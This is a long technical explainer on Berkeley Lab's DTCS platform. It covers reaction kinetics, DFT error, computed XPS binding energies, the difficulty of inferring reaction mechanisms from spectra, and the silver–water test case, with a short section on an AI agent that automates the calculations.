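Hydrogen follows the same equation as hydroxyl, and the four shares add up to one. The vapour pressure is already part of *k*₁.

If the surface is at 298 K and the barrier to desorption is 0.50 eV, Eyring's formula gives about 22,000 desorptions per second from a filled site. If adsorbed water lies 0.05 eV above the vapour in free energy, the barrier to adsorption is 0.55 eV and an empty site fills about 3,100 times per second. A dissociation barrier of 0.90 eV gives a rate constant of 0.0037 per second. If the products lie 0.10 eV below adsorbed water, recombination has a barrier of 1.00 eV and a rate constant about 49 times smaller.

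Starting from bare metal, water covers about 12.5 per cent of the sites within a millisecond. Hydroxyl takes much longer to build up:

| Time | Adsorbed water | Hydroxyl | Hydrogen | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 11.9% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 83.4% |
| 10 minutes | 8.4% | 16.4% | 16.4% | 58.8% |
| 1 hour | 3.5% | 36.1% | 36.1% | 24.3% |
| Equilibrium | 2.2% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 15.5% |

Water hardly sticks to this surface, but its fragments do, and they fill most of the sites. Water's adsorption energy alone is therefore not enough to predict how full the surface will be.

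The timescales range from microseconds to an hour, which makes the equations slow to solve with the simplest method. That method steps forward using the current rates and becomes unstable if its steps are longer than about 80 microseconds, so it would need about 45 million steps to cover an hour. Chemists instead use solvers designed for such "stiff" equations, which can take long steps once the fast reactions have settled. These solve a network of this size in a fraction of a second on a laptop.

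Mass action also assumes that the species mix at random, so the chance of finding water beside an empty site is the product of the two shares. Real adsorbates attract and repel each other and often gather in islands or rows. Berkeley Lab says that DTCS gives the likelihood of different molecules being close to one another and can predict where oxygen-containing species will appear on silver. The equations above contain no positions, so DTCS may either use the random-mixing estimate or follow individual sites, as in kinetic Monte Carlo, which simulates reaction events one at a time on a grid. The lab does not say which in its public account. If DTCS follows individual sites, the mass-action equations describe only an averaged version of its calculation.

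### What an error of 0.1 eV does

Because the barrier is in an exponent, an error of δ multiplies or divides the rate constant by exp(δ/*kT*). At 298 K, *kT* is 0.026 eV, so an error of 0.1 eV changes the rate about 50-fold. The reaction with the 0.75 eV barrier could then run 63 times a second or once every 38 seconds. At 798 K, *kT* is 0.069 eV, and the same error changes the rate only about fourfold. Barrier errors therefore matter less for hot catalysts than for the room-temperature surfaces that Ye and colleagues studied.

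Predicting a room-temperature reaction rate to within a factor of two requires knowing the energy barrier to within 0.018 eV, but DFT errors of 0.1 eV or more are common for reactions on metals.

In the small network, with a dissociation barrier of 0.90 eV, hydroxyl covers 16 per cent of the sites after ten minutes. Raising both the dissociation and recombination barriers by 0.1 eV reduces this to 0.5 per cent, while lowering both by 0.1 eV increases it to 41 per cent, which is already the equilibrium value. An error of 0.1 eV in either direction, which is ordinary for DFT, can therefore shift the predicted coverage to almost zero or to its equilibrium value.

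Other errors do much less harm. If the adsorption and desorption barriers are both 0.1 eV too low, the results barely change, because water adsorbs and desorbs far faster than it dissociates either way. If the free energy of adsorbed water is 0.05 eV below that of the vapour instead of 0.05 eV above it, water covers 59 per cent of the sites after ten minutes instead of 8 per cent, but the amount of hydroxyl is the same. There is more water to dissociate but fewer of the empty sites that dissociation needs, and with these numbers the two effects cancel.

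DFT errors also tend to be in the same direction for similar reactions. A functional that binds oxygen too strongly to silver will do so in every step that involves oxygen, so the predicted order in which species appear is often more reliable than the predicted times. Even so, a simulation with uncorrected DFT barriers predicts those times poorly at room temperature. To predict the next half hour of an experiment, DTCS almost certainly has to use measured spectra to correct its rates, which it does in the inverse loop.

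### Where the peaks fall

Peak positions are in much better shape. Xu, Prendergast and Qian (2022), in *Real-Space Pseudopotential Method for the Calculation of 1s Core-Level Binding Energies*, define the binding energy as a difference between two total energies:

binding energy = *E*(core hole, *N* − 1 electrons) − *E*(ground state, *N* electrons)

The chemist runs DFT once for the undisturbed system and once with an electron missing from an inner shell of the chosen atom. In the second run the other electrons can rearrange around the hole, an effect that Čechal's shell model leaves out. Chemists call this the ΔSCF method, for the difference between two self-consistent field calculations.

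In the run with the hole, an outer electron would drop into the hole unless the chemist prevented it. In molecules with several atoms of the same element, the hole may also end up on the wrong atom or spread over more than one. Kahk and Lischner (2019), in *Accurate absolute core-electron binding energies of molecules, solids and surfaces*, solved this by putting a fictitious charge of a tenth of an electron on the chosen atom during the first cycle, to attract the hole, and then removing it.

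The calculation must also use the same zero of energy as the experiment. For a metal, Kahk and Lischner put the removed electron back at the Fermi level, the reference that XPS uses for solids. This is harder for insulators, whose Fermi level lies somewhere in the gap between filled and empty levels. *Bridging classical and quantum interpretation of chemical state analysis by XPS/HAXPES* treats this problem for alumina films and also adds a correction for the inner electrons and the approximate functional. DTCS avoids the gap problem in its test case because silver is a metal.

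Kahk and Lischner checked their version of the method against 103 measured binding energies from 75 molecules. The average absolute error was 0.16 eV overall and 0.11 eV for oxygen 1s. The error was below 0.3 eV in 95 cases. The largest error, just over 1 eV, was for boron trifluoride. They suspect that their functional is less accurate when a lot of charge moves between atoms, as it does from boron to fluorine. Older calculations often missed absolute binding energies by several eV and were useful mainly for predicting shifts between compounds.

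The method is harder to check on surfaces than on molecules. Kahk and Lischner modelled copper (111) as a cluster of 163 atoms and calculated oxygen 1s energies of 532.95 eV for adsorbed water and 531.15 eV for hydroxyl. Using clusters of 42, 88 or 292 atoms instead changed the water value by less than 0.15 eV. They describe both results as within 0.35 eV of experiment, but they cite two measurements for water, 533.0 and 532.4 eV, and the calculated value is that close only to the first. For carbon monoxide, the two measured oxygen 1s energies are almost 2 eV apart, and the calculated one falls between them. These measurements differ too much to show whether the method is as accurate on metals as it is for molecules.

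When an analyst is telling two peaks apart, the gap between them matters more than their absolute positions. Kahk and Lischner's calculated values for water and hydroxyl differ by 1.8 eV, while the measurements they cite imply a gap of 1.5 or 0.9 eV. The calculated hydroxyl value is too low and the water value is about right or too high, so the errors widen the gap instead of cancelling.

Later work reports similar accuracy. In *The Role of Exchange Energy in Modeling Core-Electron Binding Energies*, Wang and Chong (2025) compared three functionals on 68 carbon 1s energies in small molecules. The one they highlight had a root-mean-square error of 0.17 eV, close to Qian's 2022 figure of about 0.15 eV. Methods based on wave functions can be more accurate, and chemists can refine them step by step, but the computation required grows steeply with the size of the system (*Accurate Core-Level Ionization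 Energies from an Affordable Second-Order Approach*). Another option, GW, computes the response to the hole without solving for the core-hole state, but its results depend heavily on the DFT functional it starts from, according to *Bridging Electron Density Relaxation and XPS Spectroscopy*.

For a platform like DTCS, computing time may matter as much as improving accuracy by the last few hundredths of an eV, because every new species needs its own pair of runs. The Qian Group has worked on reducing that time by solving the DFT equations on a grid of points in space, and its publication list includes a 2026 version of the code that uses machine learning to run faster. Others use machine learning to predict the binding energies themselves, as Hernandez Bertran, Tisi and colleagues (2026) did for a battery material in *Tracking the Lithiation State of LiₓSi from Machine-Learned XPS Binding Energies*.

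### Drawing the spectrum

With amounts and positions in hand, the last step is a sum:

signal at energy *E* = Σ (share of sites θ) × (number of oxygen atoms) × (peak shape centred on the binding energy)

A species with oxygen atoms in different surroundings, such as the three-oxygen species on silver, gets one peak for each type of surroundings. The usual peak shape combines a Gaussian curve, which accounts for blurring by the instrument, with a Lorentzian, which has longer tails and reflects the short life of the core hole. To match the raw data from an APXPS instrument, a program must also add the gas peak and a background of electrons that lost energy on the way out.

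With Kahk and Lischner's peak positions for copper, the small network's spectrum after one minute has a water peak at 532.95 eV about five times as large as the hydroxyl peak at 531.15 eV. The hydroxyl peak is twice as large as the water peak after ten minutes and ten times as large after an hour. Adsorbed hydrogen takes up as many sites as hydroxyl but never appears in the spectrum, because a hydrogen atom has no inner electrons.

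The error in the gap can change the shape of the predicted spectrum. Suppose each peak is a Gaussian 1.2 eV wide at half its height. Two such peaks can appear as separate humps only if their centres are more than about 1.0 eV apart, or farther if one is much larger. The ten-minute spectrum has two clear humps with the calculated gap of 1.8 eV, but a single lopsided hump with a gap of 0.9 eV, the smaller of the two measured values. A researcher comparing the simulated spectrum with a measured one might conclude that the network was wrong when only the peak positions were.

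*Predicting core-level X-ray photoemission spectra of oxide surfaces from first principles* (Lischner, 2026) shows how well the last step can work when the surface is not changing. Lischner calculated the oxygen 1s energy of every oxygen atom in models of a tin dioxide surface, approximating each oxygen atom with a hole as fluorine, the next element in the periodic table. A surface stripped of some of its oxygen gave one symmetric peak, as in recent measurements. The complete surface had an extra feature at low binding energy, from oxygen atoms that bridge two tin atoms. Adding hydroxyl and oxygen molecules to the stripped surface produced features at higher binding energy, in good agreement with experiments in which such surfaces had been exposed to oxygen gas.

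But Lischner chose which species to put on the surface, whereas in DTCS the reaction network is supposed to supply the amounts. A good match of peak positions does not test those amounts. *XPS analysis of polymer brush coatings* describes a similar method for a static sample, using DFT binding energies and a "pragmatic estimate" of signal strength. A reacting surface needs more than a pragmatic estimate, because the relative peak sizes are the evidence about rates.

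### An AI agent for the binding energies

Much of the work in these calculations is routine. Someone has to build the structures, write input files, submit jobs to a supercomputer, and find and rerun the ones that fail. *An Agentic Artificial-Intelligence Framework* (Shen and Qian, 2026), which the Qian Group lists as submitted, is a paper on automating DFT calculations of XPS on supercomputers. An agent here is a language model that can run software as well as produce text.

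*Science Done on a Machine by a Machine* (Dral, Nawaz and Ullah, 2026) surveys 61 such systems for computational chemistry, including this framework, and dates the framework's first public appearance to 28 July 2026. It lists three tasks for the framework: generating structures, electronic-structure calculations, and DFT for repeating structures such as crystals. The framework's developers wrote the functions in advance, and the agent runs on LangGraph, a common software tool for organising an agent's steps. In systems of this kind, the language model mainly chooses which function to use and with what settings. This limits both what the agent can do and how it can go wrong. Newer systems often write their own code as they go.

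Dral and colleagues classify the scope of Shen and Qian's framework as a single calculation. This is their lowest level, below an "in silico experiment", in which the agent plans a series of calculations and analyses the results. They assign levels by what a paper demonstrates, so the framework may be capable of more. They do not list free energies or reaction barriers among its tasks, and few of the 61 systems attempt to calculate barriers. Judging by their entry, Shen and Qian have automated the part of the forward calculation that places the peaks, but not the part that sets the rates, where DFT errors matter most.

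Neither the survey nor the group's page gives the framework's test results, and other systems offer only a rough guide. Dral and colleagues report that Aitomia, their earlier agent, succeeded in 99.6 per cent of simple single tasks, but in 70.9 and 45.6 per cent of tasks that required more autonomy. *ChemGraph-XANES* (2026) describes an agent for X-ray absorption, a related technique, that also uses prewritten functions. The agent automates the workflow, but the paper states that the work is not a comprehensive benchmark of how faithful the spectra are.

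A job can finish without an error message and still have the core hole on the wrong atom. Dral and colleagues want developers to check separately whether an agent chose a valid procedure, carried it out correctly and drew conclusions that its calculations support. Kahk and Lischner's 103 molecular energies would be an obvious first test for an XPS agent.

The framework also seems to be separate from DTCS. In its list, the group labels the DTCS study "LDRD", for the lab's internal research fund, and Shen and Qian's paper "ISAAC". *ISAAC* is a U.S. Department of Energy project in which six national laboratories, including Berkeley Lab, are building AI agents that weigh competing explanations of how catalysts work. The agents use tools for spectral analysis and first-principles calculation, and an automated XPS calculation would be a natural tool for them. It could also supply binding energies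 to DTCS, but the lab's public account of DTCS does not mention it.

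## From a measured spectrum back to the reactions

The forward loop computes a spectrum from a list of reactions and rates. Researchers at a beamline have the spectrum and want the reactions, and Berkeley Lab calls working in this direction the "inverse loop" of DTCS. The inverse loop is harder because many different sets of reactions and rates can produce nearly the same series of spectra, while each set produces only one series. Medford, Whittaker and colleagues (2025), in *Prospects for Using Artificial Intelligence to Understand Intrinsic Kinetics*, call this the "many-to-one" challenge of catalysis. They write that a kinetic model can have hundreds or thousands of parameters, so it is difficult to find even one set of parameter values that matches the measurements, and there are probably other matching sets that nobody has looked for.

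### One best fit, or a range of answers

The most direct approach is trial and error. A program picks a network, guesses its rates, runs the forward calculation, compares the result with the measured spectra and adjusts the guess. It needs a number to say how bad each guess is, and the usual choice is:

mismatch = Σ [(measured signal − simulated signal) / noise]²

The sum covers every energy in every spectrum. Dividing by the noise, the typical random error at that point, makes unreliable points count for less. The program then searches for the rates that give the smallest mismatch. If the network is right and the noise estimate is accurate, the smallest mismatch should roughly equal the number of data points. A much larger value means something is wrong or missing.

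A single best fit gives no hint of how many other sets of rates would have done almost as well. Bayesian inference does, because it gives every set of rates a probability:

P(rates | spectra) ∝ P(spectra | rates) × P(rates)

The last term, the prior, is how plausible the rates were before anyone took a spectrum. DFT is a natural source for it. If DFT gives a barrier of 0.90 eV with an error of 0.1 eV, the prior puts the room-temperature rate within a factor of about 50 of the calculated value. The middle term, the likelihood, is how probable the measured spectra would be if those rates were correct. *Enforcing Thermodynamic Consistency in Parameter Optimization and Bayesian Inference* (2026) states the usual assumption that each measurement equals the model's output plus a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the likelihood is proportional to exp(−mismatch/2), so the two approaches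 use the same comparison.

The same rule can compare whole networks. A network's likelihood is averaged over all the rates that the prior allows. An extra reaction usually improves the best fit, but it also adds many combinations of rates that fit badly and lower the average. The larger network therefore has a higher likelihood only if the fit improves substantially.

### Spectra taken too late

Take a species A that turns into B and back again, on a surface that starts with only A. Suppose A turns into B at 0.03 per second and B turns back at 0.01 per second. Or suppose both reactions are ten times faster, at 0.3 and 0.1 per second. With *k*₁ and *k*₋₁ as the two rate constants, the share of B after a time *t* is:

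share of B = *k*₁/(*k*₁ + *k*₋₁) × [1 − exp(−(*k*₁ + *k*₋₁)*t*)]

The fraction in front depends only on the ratio of the rates, which is three to one in both cases, so both surfaces end up with 75 per cent B. The sum of the rates differs, and it sets how quickly each surface reaches that level.

| Time | B, with rates of 0.03 and 0.01 | B, with rates of 0.3 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.9% | 24.7% |
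| 5 seconds | 13.6% | 64.8% |
| 10 seconds | 24.7% | 73.6% |
| 1 minute | 68.2% | 75.0% |
| 5 minutes | 75.0% | 75.0% |

A researcher who takes a spectrum every five minutes cannot tell the two cases apart, because they differ by less than a thousandth of a percentage point by the first spectrum and by even less after that. Taking a spectrum every second would reveal the difference almost at once.

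This is a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the data could, even in principle, determine a single set of reactions and rates. Better software does not help because the five-minute spectra do not contain the necessary information.

Faster spectra are noisier. If a five-minute exposure collects 30,000 electrons, a one-second exposure collects 100, and a share estimated from 100 electrons is uncertain by up to five percentage points even when the peaks are well separated. But five seconds into the reaction the two cases are 51 points apart, so a noisy spectrum taken then is far more useful for telling them apart than a clean one taken later.

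Bayesian inference makes the problem visible, but its results need careful reading. Suppose the five-minute spectra give the share of B to within one percentage point. They then fix the ratio of the rates and start to rule out a sum below about 0.014 per second, but they set no upper limit on the sum, so that has to come from the prior. If the analyst treats every order of magnitude up to 1 per second as equally likely, the median estimate of the sum is about 0.12 per second. With the same spectra, raising the ceiling to 100 per second raises the median to 1.2 per second.

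*What Rate Theories Compute* (2026) reports a similar case, in which it estimates the free energy of an intermediate in the enzyme TIM. With one prior on six of the rates, the median was 7.3 kilojoules per mole, with a 90 per cent interval from 6.0 to 9.1. With a looser prior, the median was 17.2, with an interval from 7.8 to 38.2, and the top of that interval depended on the maximum allowed for the rates. The gap between the medians is about 0.1 eV, enough to change the predicted amount of the intermediate about fiftyfold at room temperature. The estimated ratio of two other forms of the enzyme hardly changed, from 0.083 to 0.085. The same data can constrain some quantities well and others very little, and running the analysis with two different priors is a simple way to identify which ones are well constrained.

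In *Model synthesis and identifiability analysis of stiff chemical reaction systems*, Dey, Tong and colleagues (2026) simulated hydrogen burning in air. They varied the rates of 19 reversible reactions by up to 50 per cent in either direction and looked for sets of rates that reproduced the mixture at one chosen instant. When that instant was after ignition, almost every set they tried matched to within one part in 100 million, because the mixture was settling into the same final state whatever the rates. When it was before ignition, the number of matching sets fell to zero as they tightened the tolerance.

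An analysis of an air-pollution model with 25 reactions used the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small changes in the rates affect the observed amounts. Each eigenvalue of the matrix corresponds to a combination of parameters, and an eigenvalue near zero means the data do not constrain that combination. The model had 26 parameters (the 25 rates and the time of the observation), but only about 17 combinations had eigenvalues clearly above zero. The analysis used exact amounts of every species at a single instant. An XPS experiment measures fewer species, with noise, but at many instants, so it could constrain the parameters better or worse.

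The water network in the previous section has the same weakness. Adsorbed water reaches equilibrium with the vapour long before anyone can record a spectrum, so the spectra determine the ratio of the adsorption and desorption rates but not the rates themselves. A researcher who wants to know how fast hydroxyl forms needs only the ratio.

### Two peaks under one band

So far the amounts of A and B have been known. In XPS, researchers have to extract them from overlapping peaks. Suppose an oxygen band consists of two equal peaks at 531.60 and 532.20 eV, each a bell curve 1.2 eV wide at half its height. Two peaks of the same width at 531.72 and 532.38 eV, in a ratio of 70 to 30, would produce a band that never differs from the first by more than 3 per cent of its height. In a quick spectrum with 100 counts at its tallest point, random noise there is about 10 per cent, which hides the difference.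 Longer exposures help, but only if the analyst also knows the widths and the background well.

The peak positions moved by 0.12 and 0.18 eV, about the typical error of a calculated binding energy. If the two species are in equilibrium, the ratio of their rate constants is 1 with the first pair of peaks and 2.3 with the second, so a typical error in the peak positions leads to an error in the inferred rate constants.

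Bayesian methods can estimate the peaks in a spectrum as well as the reaction rates. *Bayesian Spectral Deconvolution Based on Poisson Distribution* (2018) used them to choose the number of peaks in a spectrum of molybdenum disulphide, a standard test sample. *Quantifying physical insights cooperatively with exhaustive search for Bayesian spectroscopy* (2023) split a measured XPS spectrum into four components and a background. Two of the components formed a single hump, and their prior ranges overlapped. The analysis made these ranges much narrower, so that they no longer overlapped, as a researcher would hope before using the peak areas to estimate rates.

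A series of spectra gives more to work with than one, since the amounts change while each species keeps its own spectrum. Alaoui Mansouri, Ghosalya and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling Surface Chemistry of irreversible reduction of iron oxides*, used this on iron ore that they heated to 650 °C in hydrogen for up to five hours at MAX IV, a synchrotron in Sweden. They arranged the spectra in a table *D* and looked for two smaller tables whose product reproduces it:

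*D* = *C* *S*ᵀ + *E*

Here *C* is the amount of each species over time, *S* is the spectrum of each pure species, and *E* is whatever is left over. The analysis gave four components, identified as metallic iron and three iron oxides with different proportions of oxygen. This mixture is hard to fit by hand because the main iron peaks overlap and the small side peaks that distinguish the oxides are weak.

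The split is not unique, however. For any invertible matrix *T*, the tables *CT* and *T*⁻¹*S*ᵀ have the same product as the originals, so a spectrum assigned to one species could be a blend of two. Alaoui Mansouri and colleagues narrowed the choice by requiring, among other things, that no amount be negative and that the amounts add up to a fixed total. A reaction network is a stronger constraint because it allows only curves that solve its rate equations. But the analyst has to assume a network before knowing what the species are.

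*Surface Oxidation of SnTe Analyzed by Self-Consistent Fitting of all Emission Peaks* (2025) reports that fitting all of a sample's peaks together, instead of only the strongest, makes the fit significantly more reliable, because one set of components has to account for every peak.

### Two networks, the same data

Even perfect knowledge of the amounts may not be enough. Imagine that a gas deposits a species Y on a surface. In one network, Y leaves on its own. In the other, it leaves only when a gas molecule strikes it. With *p* as the gas pressure relative to its starting value, and *k* and *γ* as constants, the two networks are:

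d*Y*/d*t* = *kp* − *γY*

d*Y*/d*t* = *kp* − *γpY*

At the starting pressure, *p* is 1 and the two networks have identical equations. This is a surface version of an example in Thommen's (2026) *Limits of Inferring Parametric Response from Single-Condition Trajectories in Stochastic Reaction Networks*. Thommen proves that even the random fluctuations are the same in such a case, so the researcher can't tell the networks apart by recording for longer or using a better detector, but can by changing the pressure. If the pressure doubles, the steady amount of Y doubles in the first network but stays the same in the second, where only the speed at which Y arrives and leaves changes.

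Sometimes different reaction rates in a single network give the same average amounts. In an example from *Identifiability of SDEs for reaction networks* (2025), a species can disappear or make a copy of itself. Rates of 1.5 and 1 give the same equation for its average amount as rates of 2 and 1.5, because only the difference between the two rates affects the average. The faster pair would produce larger random fluctuations, but XPS smooths them out by averaging over billions of surface sites.

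The species an experimenter can measure also affect what can be identified, as *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (2026) shows for a small chemical network. XPS does not detect hydrogen. This did not matter in the water network, because every hydroxyl came with one hydrogen atom. If hydrogen atoms could also pair up and leave as gas, the researcher would have to infer how many remained from how quickly hydroxyl turned back into water.

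Esquivel, Campos-Gonzalez-Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Neural Posterior Estimation and Model Selection for Chemical Reaction Networks*, tested how often this kind of ambiguity matters in practice. They trained neural networks to choose among three mechanisms for a catalytic reaction and estimate the rates at the same time. On simulated data with realistic noise, the method identified the right mechanism 94 per cent of the time, and 92 per cent when it had only ten measurements of the product per experiment. Most of the mistakes in that harder test came from confusing two mechanisms that differ mainly at the start of the reaction. The probabilities the method assigned were, on average, within 1 per cent of its actual success rate.

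One reverse rate, however, remained so uncertain that its estimated range covered most of the ten orders of magnitude allowed at the outset. When Esquivel and colleagues moved to real measurements of an unwanted side reaction, they got a 92 per cent probability for one of three explanations of why the catalyst stops working, but wide ranges for most of the rates. This matters for DTCS, which is supposed to find both reactions and rates, because confidence in one can differ greatly from confidence in the other.

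### What the lab says its AI does

According to Berkeley Lab's announcement, the inverse loop takes experimental data and "solves for the underlying chemical mechanisms", and data from the APXPS instrument "teaches DTCS's AI algorithms" which mechanisms and kinetic parameters led to the current observation. The lab says it is training the algorithms with new data for DTCS 2.0, and Crumlin calls the platform a "computational, machine-learning construct". NERSC repeats this account, and neither organization names the algorithm in it.

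The wording fits at least two different designs. The software might work on each experiment separately, adjusting the rates until the simulated spectra match the measured ones. Or it might use a model, trained in advance on many examples, that maps new spectra to an answer in a single step. The remark about teaching the algorithms with instrument data sounds more like adjusting the rates for each experiment, but the plan to train them further sounds more like a model trained in advance. A platform could also combine the two, using a trained model to make a first guess and then refining it.

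The phrase "solves for" the mechanisms is also ambiguous. It could mean that DTCS chooses from a list of reaction networks that chemists wrote down, or that it proposes reactions nobody had listed, which is much harder. The lab does not specify which in its public account.

### Methods that could do the job

Several general methods for problems of this kind could in principle be used in an inverse loop, but the lab does not specify in its public account which of them, if any, DTCS uses.

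Searching for reaction rates can take thousands or millions of simulator runs. Researchers can instead run the simulator many times in advance, train a neural network to reproduce its output, and search with the much faster network. The networks that Dey and colleagues trained had average relative errors between about 0.001 and 0.1 per cent. They predicted the ignition time of a hydrogen mixture well but missed the height of its sharp peaks, and their design did not ensure that their predictions conserved mass.

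A neural network can also learn to infer reaction rates from chemical amounts. Dey and colleagues used a design called an inVAErt network. Many sets of rates lead to the same amounts, so during training the network also learns a few extra numbers that identify which of the matching sets it started from. A user who supplies the measured amounts and repeatedly draws the extra numbers at random gets many sets of rates that fit, which shows how much the rates can vary while still matching the data.

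The system analysed new data in seconds because it had done most of the computation before the experiment. Esquivel and colleagues ran 936,000 simulations for each mechanism, and preparing the system took about 25 hours. A conventional Bayesian method needed 928,605 simulations for a single data set, and assigned a 53 per cent probability to the wrong mechanism and 47 per cent to the right one. The trained system would be ideal at a beamline if the researchers had guessed the right candidate mechanisms. Adding a new one took almost 26 hours of further simulation and training, which could easily be longer than the beam time. Accuracy also fell to 86 per cent with a fourth mechanism, although Esquivel and colleagues expect a larger network to recover most of the loss.

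A small mass-action network may not need any of this, because it can be solved so quickly that an ordinary search over a few rates could finish in minutes. Substitutes matter more if the simulation follows individual surface sites or the search must also recalculate energies.

**Gaussian processes** also replace a slow simulator, but their predictions come with an error bar. The method assumes that similar rates give similar spectra. It predicts the spectrum for a new set of rates from a weighted combination of existing simulations, usually giving the most weight to those with similar rates. The error bar is narrow near existing simulations and widens away from them, so a program can use it to choose the next simulation or measurement. Gaussian processes work well with tens or hundreds of simulations, but in the standard version, the computing time grows with the cube of that number. They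 also become unwieldy when many rates vary at once.

**Physics-informed neural networks.** Here a neural network represents the amounts of the species as smooth curves over time, and training minimises two things together:

total error = mismatch with the data + weight × (violation of the rate equations)²

The rate constants are adjustable numbers in the second term, so training fits the curves and the rates together, without a separate simulator. Nasruddin, Islam and Vernuccio (2025) estimated rate constants in a flow reactor with errors below 2 per cent, even when data were scarce, in *Hybridised mechanistic and machine learning digital twins*. *Fitting micro-kinetic models to transient kinetics of temporal analysis of product reactors* (2024) applies a related method to catalysts that receive short pulses of gas.

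Surface reactions are hard for this method. Dey and colleagues note that physics-informed networks in their original form fail on stiff problems. The small water reaction network is stiff because its rate constants for desorption and dissociation differ by a factor of about six million. Later variants treat fast and slow processes separately, so stiffness is more a reason to choose the variant carefully than to rule the method out.

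Any trained method also needs examples with known answers, and those are scarce in XPS. Saddiq, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A Shift-Invariant Deep Learning Framework for Automated Analysis of XPS Spectra*, found no public collection large enough, so they mixed 104 measured polymer spectra into 100,000 artificial ones. Their network correctly identified every chemical group in about 82 per cent of spectra, even when they shifted whole spectra by up to 3 eV to imitate electrical charging. Simpler networks did so in less than 55 per cent. Training on published fits instead would reproduce the mistakes in them. *Following the Propagation of Erroneous X-ray Photoelectron Spectroscopy Peak Fitting* (2024) found that many researchers who cited a faulty fit made different errors in their own fits rather than copying it. A simulator like the one in DTCS can produce unlimited spectra with known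 answers, though these are only as realistic as the simulator.

### Why a good fit is not yet a mechanism

With enough adjustable rates, the inverse loop is likely to return a network whose spectra closely match the measured ones, and some other network might match just as well. The examples above support this. An error in one part of the model can also distort another part without spoiling the fit, as when a misplaced peak changes the estimated rates. Medford and colleagues make a similar point about the calculation that converts a model's output into what the instrument records. Researchers often leave it out, which adds an error that nobody has estimated.

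A more serious concern is that the list of candidates may be incomplete. The 92 per cent probability that Esquivel and colleagues report assumes that one of their three explanations is true. If none is, the method still divides 100 per cent among them. They acknowledge this, and name a way of flagging data that fit no candidate as a priority for future work. It is easy to leave something out when describing a surface, and *Machine Learning and Data-Driven Methods in Computational Surface and Interface Science* (2025) identifies ensuring that the listed sites and reactions represent the real system as one of the field's key challenges.

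Two reaction networks that predict the same spectrum at one temperature and pressure, or late in a reaction, will often predict different spectra under other conditions or at earlier times, so the usual way to tell them apart is to change the conditions. For example, two possible reactions could both have a rate constant of 1.3 per second at 298 K, but activation energies of 0.75 eV and 0.50 eV. In the Arrhenius equation, the logarithm of a rate constant varies linearly with 1/temperature, and the activation energy sets the slope. Warming the surface by 50 degrees would therefore speed up the first reaction about 66-fold and the second about 16-fold, and a few spectra taken at the right moments would show which one was occurring.

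Measuring spectra at more temperatures helps when the analyst requires one set of activation energies to explain them all. If every rate can instead take a new value at each temperature, each new batch of spectra adds more unknowns. *Quantifying Errors in Chemical Kinetics* (2026) points out that fitting a straight line in this way is inappropriate for reactions that do not follow the Arrhenius equation. Warming a crystal can also rearrange its surface or reduce the number of molecules on it, in which case the researcher is no longer studying quite the same reaction.

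Pressure distinguishes the two networks in Thommen's example. Thommen also mentions the alternative of knowing from other chemistry which steps involve the gas. Spectra taken over time help if they record the surface while it is changing, and a sudden change of pressure can disturb a surface that has already settled. Medford and colleagues add that such experiments can distinguish species that take part in a reaction from those that merely sit on the surface.

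Beam time is limited, so the order in which conditions are measured matters. Medford and colleagues recommend keeping a large collection of models that all fit the data so far, then choosing the experiment for which the models' predictions differ most. They describe a study of exhaust gas on platinum that simulated 2,000 versions of the reaction, each with slightly different DFT energies, in a few hours on a computer cluster. Comparing the simulations with measurements taken as the catalyst warmed up showed which version of DFT agreed best.

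This is where an inverse loop at the beamline could be most valuable. The lab says the simulations in DTCS predict which experimental parameters to explore next. If those suggestions come from comparing rival networks, the platform would do what the sceptical chemist asks for while the sample is still in place. But an experiment suggested by a single best fit may only refine the rates of a wrong network.

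Varying the conditions answers the objection well when the rival network is among the candidates. The answer is weaker when the true network is missing, although a wrong network is less likely to match spectra at five temperatures than at one, and a large remaining mismatch would be a warning. Varying the conditions may not help at all if every candidate relies on the same wrong peak assignment, a mistake chemists may have made with oxygen on silver.

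## The test on silver and water

Berkeley Lab tested DTCS on silver and water, a system the platform's leaders already knew well. In 2019, Qian, Crumlin and four colleagues had published a reaction network for water on silver, along with calculated spectra and measurements to compare them with. They did by hand much of what the forward loop does in software, and their study is the most likely benchmark for the test.

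### Why silver and water

Berkeley Lab describes the interface between silver and water as a fundamental catalytic system that also matters for batteries and corrosion prevention. Under an applied voltage, silver turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide, a raw material for synthetic fuels. Ye and colleagues note that silver is particularly good at making carbon monoxide rather than hydrogen gas. The reaction depends on the water and oxygen atoms on the surface, while hydroxyl may hinder it by occupying the best sites. Knowing how much of each of these is present would therefore help researchers improve the catalyst.

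Silver is also the industrial catalyst for making ethylene oxide, an ingredient of plastics and polyester. *Ag(111) Remains Significantly Reduced In Situ under Simulated Ethylene Epoxidation Conditions* (Happel, Azizli and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection that the ethylene oxide market will be worth about $43 billion a year by 2030. Chemists still disagree about which form of oxygen on the silver converts ethylene into ethylene oxide.

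In batteries and corrosion, the silver usually sits in a solution. *Structure and dynamics of the interface between a Ag single crystal electrode* (2002) followed an Ag(111) electrode in sodium hydroxide as the voltage rose. Hydroxide ions stuck to the metal first, and the silver began to oxidise at a voltage about 0.8 volts higher. Silver–zinc batteries depend on this kind of oxidation. The 2019 study used water vapour with no voltage or dissolved salt, so it covers only the first steps of what happens in a battery.

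The system is also convenient because it consists of one metal and one small molecule, and because every species of interest except hydrogen contains oxygen and so appears in the oxygen 1s band.

### The 2019 study

In *Initial steps in forming the electrode electrolyte interface* (2019), Jin Qian, Yifan Ye, Hao Yang, Junko Yano, Ethan Crumlin and William Goddard combined DFT calculations with APXPS measurements of water on Ag(111). Qian had just completed a doctorate at Caltech under Goddard. Qian's thesis, *From Quantum Mechanics to Experimental Observables* (2019), includes a prepublication version of the study. It explains the method at length, though some details may differ from the journal version.

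The team first used DFT to find which species would be stable on the silver, then calculated binding energies and amounts in much the same order as the forward loop. They fitted the measured spectra with peaks at the calculated spacings and compared the peak areas with the predicted amounts.

In the calculations, oxygen atoms and hydroxyl settle in the hollows between three silver atoms, while a lone water molecule sits on top of a single silver atom. Water binds more strongly if it can form a hydrogen bond with a neighboring oxygen atom or hydroxyl. More water can then gather on top, which the team calls multilayer water. The journal abstract lists five observable species: oxygen, hydroxyl, water bonded to oxygen, water bonded to hydroxyl, and multilayer water. The thesis also has five peaks, but it includes lone water and combines the two kinds of hydrogen-bonded water into one peak. It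 reports that all the calculated peak positions were within 0.1 eV of the measured ones.

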